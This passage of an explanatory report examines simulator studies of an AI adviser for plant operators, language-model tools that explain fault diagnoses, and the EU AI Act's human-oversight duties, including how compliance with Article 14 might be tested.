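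Moving the procedures from paper to the screen had smaller effects. In the first scenario, people responded faster. In the second, fewer did badly, but fewer were among the fastest. In the third, they acknowledged fewer alarms and were about as likely to fail as with paper.

The adviser made the largest difference. People who had it triggered fewer alarms in the first two scenarios, probably because they acted before one problem could cause another. Mietkiewicz and colleagues give the average times:

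| Scenario and measure | On-screen procedures | With AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1: fault to taking manual control | 276 s | 107 s |
| 1: fault to final nitrogen setting | 339 s | 259 s (could be chance) |
| 2: fault to taking manual control | 267 s | 63 s |
| 2: fault to switching to the backup | 361 s | 155 s |
| 3: fault to taking manual control | 190 s | 117 s (could be chance) |
| 3: time before cooling went out of control | 788 s | 680 s (could be chance) |

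In the last row, a longer time is better, so the AI group did slightly worse if the difference is real.

The gains in the first two scenarios are too large to be luck, but they have two probable causes. The adviser's instructions were clearer, and they came earlier because it could detect a fault before any alarm sounded. An ordinary alarm with a more sensitive trigger might have given operators some of that extra time. Testing a group that got the early warning without the recommended steps would have shown how much each contributed.

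Faster reactions also did not measurably reduce failures, as the AI group and the on-screen group had similar failure rates in all three scenarios. In the first scenario, almost everyone succeeded, so there was little room to improve. The extra minutes could still matter in a real plant if a second fault followed.

Each comparison covered more than thirty measures, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. This calls for caution about the benefit of coloured alarms in the third scenario, but not about the adviser's effect on reaction times.

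### Why the adviser did not help in the alarm flood

The third scenario is the closest to Toledo, and the only clear difference there was that people with the adviser acknowledged more alarms. Amazu and colleagues used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success:

| Set-up | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| White alarms, paper | 22% | 31% |
| Coloured alarms, paper | 52% | 38% |
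| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures, AI | 31% | 45% |

The AI group ranks third in the Bayesian network and first in the logistic regression. The regression treats the four set-ups as equal steps on a scale, so if more support helps on average, it tends to put the AI group on top. The Bayesian network does not rely on equal steps and is a better guide to the order. Amazu and colleagues suggest from its ranking that paper procedures with coloured alarms may work best in very difficult situations. That goes too far, because the direct comparison of paper with on-screen procedures found no significant difference in failures, and they did not compare paper directly with AI.

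A likelier explanation for the weak result is that the adviser could help less in the third scenario. In the first two, it could recommend an action that solved the problem. In the third, it could only tell the operator to call the supervisor and then suggest cooling temperatures until someone else made the repair. Mietkiewicz and colleagues had also judged that modelling the whole process was not feasible, so they built a smaller model for this scenario alone.

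The alarms also distracted participants. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that no participant concentrated solely on the reactor alarm, although the supervisor had told them to concentrate on it. An adviser that adds another message during an alarm flood competes with the alarms for the operator's attention. Fatigue may also have contributed, because this scenario always came last.

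The researchers tested the adviser only on the three faults they had built it for. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when a fault is missing from the model, which is when Bainbridge expected operators to need the most skill.

### Workload and understanding

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the adviser reduced workload, but their evidence is mixed. On a standard questionnaire, people with the adviser reported less frustration than those with on-screen procedures alone, but their overall scores and their ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort were about the same. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of 41 participants, found that pupils were 5% to 9% smaller in the group with the adviser. Pupils widen with mental effort, so this suggests a lower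 workload, but they also respond to light, so the difference could reflect where on the screen people looked. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly.

The adviser may also have left people with a poorer understanding of the plant. The researchers asked three questions during each scenario and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The AI group scored lower overall, although the two groups rated their own situation awareness about equally in a questionnaire afterwards. Mietkiewicz and colleagues blame over-reliance on the adviser.

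The two groups got slightly different tests. On the first question, people without the adviser had to say which alarm to check first and why, while people with it had to say what its advice was about. The AI group also got that question as early as the second minute, and the other group got it at about the sixth. But the third question, about what would change in the plant after the operator's action, was worded the same for everyone, and the AI group apparently scored lower on that too. The AI group therefore probably did understand less, though how much less is uncertain.

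Amazu and colleagues report how helpful people found each version of the alarms and procedures. In the alarm flood, people rated coloured alarms 4.1 out of 5 on average for showing priorities, and white alarms 2.2. They rated on-screen procedures no higher than paper ones.

### What people did with the advice

Amazu and colleagues' observations during the sessions help explain how a good recommendation can fail. Several participants did not notice the advice straight away, and others skipped steps in it. Some tried to follow both the adviser and the on-screen procedure, but the two seemed to conflict because the adviser's version was shorter, and these participants tended to give up on the adviser. Others turned to the adviser only when they had no time to work through the full procedure.

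Simpler design faults also mattered. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close the tank diagram, because both buttons were blue.

The researchers recommend hiding the adviser's suggestions until operators ask for them because they cannot solve a problem alone. This could protect operators' understanding of the plant, but they would lose much of the head start that probably made the adviser useful. In the medical trials, too, asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's had no clear advantage. A compromise would be to announce the fault immediately and show the recommended steps only on request, but the researchers did not test this.

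Experienced operators might gain less from such software because they already know the right response, or they might use it better because they can recognise bad advice. The experiment cannot show which, because its participants were students with less than an hour of training. It is good evidence that early, specific advice helps novices respond faster to faults the software covers, but much weaker evidence of how that advice would affect a professional crew in a real emergency.

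### A language model that explains a diagnosis

Reactor operators also need to know why a diagnosis is right before they act on it. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) combined a language model with PRO-AID, a diagnosis program from Argonne National Laboratory. According to Menser's *Staying Ahead of the Curve* (2024), Argonne and Idaho National Laboratory had by then collaborated on this kind of work for nearly ten years.

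PRO-AID compares plant readings with physical equations that should hold when everything works. It treats a mismatch as a symptom and works out which faults could cause the symptoms it finds. In a hypothetical example, three flow meters, A, B and C, sit in that order on a pipe with no branches, so their readings should agree.

| Fault | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter B is broken | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
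| The pipe leaks between A and B | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |

If A and C agree but B differs from both, the pattern fits a broken meter and rules out a leak as the only fault. An operator can also reason in reverse, assuming the meter is broken and checking whether the symptoms follow. Nuclear Engineering International's *LLMs and fault diagnosis* points out that operators naturally make this kind of check, so a display should give them the information they need for it.

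PRO-AID makes the diagnosis, not the language model. A "symbolic engine" turns PRO-AID's reasoning into a structured record and limits what the language model can produce from it. The language model then puts the record into plain English and answers operators' questions. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* quotes Argonne's claim that this "acts to eliminate hallucinations" (statements the model has made up).

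With free text, the language model interprets the measurements itself. It might convincingly report a leak when the readings indicate a broken meter, and the operator would have no record to check the report against. The constrained version makes such an error less likely and easier to catch. However, it does not help if PRO-AID's equations leave out the real fault, because the language model will then explain the wrong diagnosis just as clearly. This is worrying because explanations in the medical experiments often failed to stop doctors from following wrong advice.

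Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory tested the system at a facility for components that work in liquid sodium, where it identified a faulty sensor and explained the problem. Finding one fault shows that the method can work, but not how often it would be right, although the laboratory advertises "unprecedented precision". The facility has no reactor, so the test also could not show how a crew would use the explanation in a reactor emergency.

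*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a freer approach, in which a language model received 31 live measurements from a laboratory rig and advised on starting it up. The model correctly attributed the zero power to the fully inserted control rod rather than to equipment failure. It recommended moving the rod in 5% steps, with a 30-second pause after each. Such exact figures resemble a written procedure, so an operator needs to know whether they come from the rig's real limits or are the model's estimate.

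*Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) falls between the two. Depending on the question, the software either runs diagnostic tools or adds facts about the plant to the language model's prompt. An operator should be able to see which it has done, because the language model does more of the reasoning in the second case.

### From prototypes to reactor control rooms

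*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) describes the nuclear industry's use of language models as still limited in July 2026. The study tested models on the exam that American reactor operators take, and argues that a pass would support using a model as a "digital co-pilot". A pass would show that the model knows the material, but not that operators make better decisions with its help. Goh and colleagues found this gap with doctors.

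The evidence on how operators would respond is thin. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers for Idaho National Laboratory and noted that researchers had not yet studied trust in language models under the particular risks of running a nuclear plant. They point out that operators who miss a chatbot's mistake may draw the wrong conclusion, while those who notice it may stop trusting the tool even when it is right. The team was testing whether colour-coding helps people judge a model's answers, and comparing university students with laboratory employees, but neither group can represent a licensed crew.

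AI tools for office and maintenance work are further along. In November 2024 the owner of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, announced that staff would use a generative AI tool to search the plant's documents. A search tool can return the wrong page, but staff can read the original document before doing anything to the reactor.

The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI sorts possible uses by who makes the decision, from software that assists a person to software that acts alone, and suggests that more autonomous systems may need closer scrutiny. Every advisory system described here is near the low end of that scale. But the scale could understate a system's influence on an operator who has seconds to decide and usually accepts its advice.

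### Displays that adapt to the operator

A display could also show less, or offer more help, when the operator is overloaded. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), from the formaldehyde project, proposes advice that depends on the state of both the plant and the operator. The software first has to recognise that an operator is struggling, preferably without requiring crews to wear eye trackers.

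Amazu and colleagues tested whether the simulator's records could reveal this. Their Bayesian network used data such as the number of alarms, the diagrams people opened and the time they took to respond. It correctly classified about 90% of outcomes as success or failure, compared with 72% for always guessing "success". It identified 78% of the failures, and 84% of its failure predictions were correct.

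These results are promising, but a display could not yet use them. The model's inputs included the scenario each person was in and totals from the whole session, such as the final number of alarms. A control room would need a prediction several minutes into an unknown fault, while there was still time to help. The strongest predictor was the number of alarms, which may reflect the state of the plant more than the operator.

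The main objection to adaptive displays is that a changing layout can confuse operators, who rely on knowing where things are when they are under pressure. A control that moves or changes its meaning as the workload rises creates a new mode to keep track of when operators are already busy. The software might also hide the wrong thing, as the operator at Toledo did when he shelved two alarms.

Designers can avoid much of this by leaving alarms and controls where they are and changing only the contents of one reserved area. The formaldehyde plant's advice box worked this way, though some people still overlooked it. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe a related system by Kang and Lee (2022) for nuclear emergencies, which selects the most relevant tasks and information as the plant's condition changes. In simulated emergencies, the system shortened response times and reduced workload compared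 with ordinary procedures, but the tests did not measure situation awareness. A fair trial of an adaptive display would need to measure it and include some cases in which the software hides something the operator needs.

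## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to design for human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act may soon require a company that sells an AI adviser for control rooms in the European Union to design it so that operators can oversee it. The Act, passed in 2024, covers AI in all kinds of products and services. After amendments in 2026, the duty applies from December 2027 at the earliest. Article 14 lists what operators must be able to do, but not what their screens should look like, and the European standard meant to supply the detail is still a draft.

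### Which systems count as high-risk

Article 14 covers only "high-risk" AI systems. A system can qualify if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. It can also qualify if it falls under the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the act, such as hiring, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure.

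A safety component either performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of software that predicts runaway pressure in a vessel and triggers a shutdown.

Many of the systems in the accidents above would fall outside Article 14 even if they used AI. DATUREX's *Recital 55*, a copy of the act's explanatory text, lists the covered infrastructure as digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not list refineries or chemical plants, so an AI adviser at Toledo would probably have fallen under Article 14 only as a safety component of regulated equipment. Cars, aircraft, ships and trains stay under their own safety laws, and Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

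Software that only advises an operator is the hardest to classify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on draft guidelines, classifies as high-risk a tool that detects anomalies in grid data if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown. But a tool that warns grid operators of a coming outage is not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and does not act by itself. The Commission reasons that a false warning would not cause an outage.

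This reasoning leaves out missed warnings. A grid operator who relies on a warning tool could, like Skitka's students, miss events the tool does not flag. The Commission does consider missed warnings in another example on the same page. It treats software that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, partly because a failure could leave people on a bridge as it collapses.

The Act also exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, and providers assess this risk themselves. The exemption can cover software not meant to replace or influence a judgement someone has already made. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that people may still rely too much on a system meant only to support them. The medical trials support this objection, since physicians who had already written down their own answers often changed them after consulting an AI.

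### What Article 14 requires of providers

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Providers can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it to take.

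The provider must enable the people overseeing the system to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions.
- Remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations.
- Interpret its output correctly.
- Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
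- Intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

The words "safe state" matter because switching off a machine does not undo what it has done, as the Ethiopian Airlines pilots found after they disconnected the electric trim.

Article 14 does not mention how noticeable a warning should be. The closest passage in the act is Recital 73, which calls for mechanisms that help a person decide whether, when and how to intervene. The American rule for cockpit alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, is much more specific about how noticeable an alert should be.

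A separate rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum where two confirmations would be disproportionate. The act does not require a second person to confirm an AI system's advice about a valve or a power grid.

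### What Article 26 requires of the user organisation

The act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which would help investigators work out what an operator saw.

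The Act's division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias very well. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many alarms, tasks and hours of work an operator has. Only the article on the provider's duties mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to provide training and support should also cover it. This reading is reasonable, but the Act does not state it explicitly.

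### When the duties begin, and the missing standards

The duties for listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

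| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has recognised, is presumed to comply with the parts of the act that the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, then adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). By October 2026 the EU had recognised only one of the standards, on quality management.

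The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, reached public consultation in August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's page for the draft, gives 7 October as the closing date for comments. The draft has clauses on how quickly a person must react, how to handle overload, and cases where no one could intervene in time. It also has a clause on testing for automation bias, but DIN's contents list shows that the whole section on this bias is at most a page long.

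BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as intended mainly for providers and not specific to any sector. The draft is therefore unlikely to set numerical limits like those ISA-18.2 gives for plant alarms. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own *Human oversight guideline*.

### Testing Article 14 on a valve recommendation

In this hypothetical example, a plant treats gas for a city's supply. An AI adviser predicts that the pressure in a vessel will exceed its limit in ten minutes and recommends closing the inlet valve to 40%. The example assumes that the adviser counts as high-risk under the Act. Each verdict below covers only one duty, so a design that meets that duty could still be part of an unlawful system.

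| Screen design | Duty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The valve moves only if the operator confirms, and "accept" and "reject" are equally easy to reach | Override | Complies |
| The screen shows the readings behind the advice and warns when one is missing | Understand and interpret | Complies |
| "Stop" turns off the adviser and returns the valve to its ordinary controls, at a safe setting | Safe halt | Complies |
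| The valve moves automatically and the operator cannot cancel or reverse it | Override | Fails |
| The adviser keeps giving advice after its pressure sensor fails, with no sign of the fault | Monitor | Fails |
| "Stop" also cuts power to the valve, which opens fully | Safe halt | Fails |
| "Accept" is a large button and "reject" is three menus down | Override | Undecided |
| A message about automation bias appears at each login | Awareness | Undecided |
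| The advice is marked "92% confident", with no record of how often such advice is right | Interpret | Undecided |
| The advice appears during an alarm flood | Effective oversight | Undecided |

A provider could argue that the design with the hidden "reject" button complies, because the operator can still refuse. A regulator could answer that operators in a hurry will tend to press the large button, so they cannot oversee the system "effectively". The regulator has the better argument, but a provider could not be sure of the outcome before launch from the article's wording alone.

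The alarm flood is a harder case because the provider designs the adviser but not the other alarms on the console. Article 14 sets no minimum time for the operator to decide and no maximum number of competing messages. It also does not specify whether the adviser should wait for the operator's own judgement, or whether it should show one option or several. The FDA's guidance on medical software does name time pressure and single answers as possible causes of automation bias.

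General wording lets the same article cover surgical robots and gas valves, and it won't go out of date as soon as a detailed rule about buttons would. But general wording also makes the standard very important. Without one, providers will have to guess what regulators will accept, and careless providers can defend almost any screen.

### Awareness may not reduce the bias

A person can know about automation bias and still be affected by it. Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists mainly treat it as a problem of attention, caused by factors such as tiredness, workload and the design of the interface. A warning about the bias does not give a busy operator more time to check a reading. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from errors in ChatGPT's advice.

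Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. They argue that, because Article 14 demands effective oversight, providers must take measures that make automation bias less likely. Under their reading, the login message in the gas plant, otherwise an undecided case, would clearly fail if it had no effect on operators. Courts have not had a chance to rule on this because the duty does not yet apply.

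A provider could also overcorrect for automation bias and make operators distrust good advice. The act names no other psychological bias, but people sometimes reject an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. In a gas plant, wrongly rejecting a recommendation to close a valve could be as dangerous as wrongly accepting one. Providers therefore need to measure both kinds of mistake.

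### The moral crumple zone

Another objection is that an oversight duty can make a person responsible for a machine they cannot really control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". An operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system's makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the crash of Air France 447.

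Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies may then make a flawed algorithm look acceptable while shifting responsibility away from the agency and the vendor. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using one at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

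Article 14 is less open to this criticism than a rule that only puts a person in charge, because it places the design duty on the provider. An operator accused of following bad advice could argue that a hidden "reject" button was the provider's breach. Article 26 also requires the overseer to have authority and support, so a company that punishes operators for every shutdown would have a weak defence. The French appeal court's ruling against Airbus shows that judges can hold a manufacturer responsible for a missing cockpit message even when pilots also made mistakes.

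The risk remains where an operator can override the system's advice but lacks the time or information to decide whether she should. The log would show that she clicked "accept", and her employer could present this as a free decision. To judge whether it was, an investigator would need to know how long the advice had been on the screen and what else she was dealing with. The advisory system's log might not include other alarms she was handling.

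There is some evidence that human oversight works, contrary to the forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, which says there is none. The Lion Air crew who flew the night before the crash overrode a faulty system and landed safely, though they had a third pilot's help and more time than many operators have.

### Checking documents or testing operators

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button and that the operator has been told about automation bias. This takes little effort, but the gas plant could tick both boxes even if its operators accepted every wrong recommendation. The alternative is to watch people use the system and measure whether they notice errors and override them correctly.

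Logs alone cannot replace such a test. Suppose an operator accepted all of the adviser's last 400 recommendations, usually within two seconds. This suggests that she did not check them, but if all 400 were right, she made no mistakes in accepting them. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision rarely proves bias, and they expect courts to rely on experts who review working conditions and records such as time stamps. A test with deliberate errors would give more direct evidence.

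Such a test need not be enormous. Suppose a provider wants to show that operators catch more than 90% of wrong recommendations. If they caught only 90%, the chance that 29 operators, each shown one error, would all catch it is:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

A perfect result from 29 operators would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the true rate is above 90%, at least for errors like those in the test. If one operator missed an error, the provider would have to test more people. The provider would also have to include correct recommendations in the test, since an operator who rejected everything would catch every error.

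Langer and colleagues warn that these studies need specialist skills and money, that the results may not apply to another workplace, and that it is unclear how often to repeat the studies after software updates. They suggest combining the methods by starting with a checklist, then testing with users if the answer is unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias. They think testing each oversight arrangement could be the best method, but doubt that lawmakers would require it for every high-risk system.

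A sensible compromise would be to require tests where a wrong decision could kill people and the operator has little time to act. Safety-critical plants are also easier to test than hiring software. Experts may disagree about whether a shortlist of candidates is fair, but a simulator can show whether closing a valve would have kept the pressure below its limit.

The test has to include the conditions in which operators receive the advice, unlike Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, which left out the accompanying alerts. Operators who expect planted errors will also be more alert than they would be on an ordinary night shift. The provider can test the adviser in a simulator before selling it, but the gas plant would have to repeat the test with its own crew and console and a realistic number of alarms.
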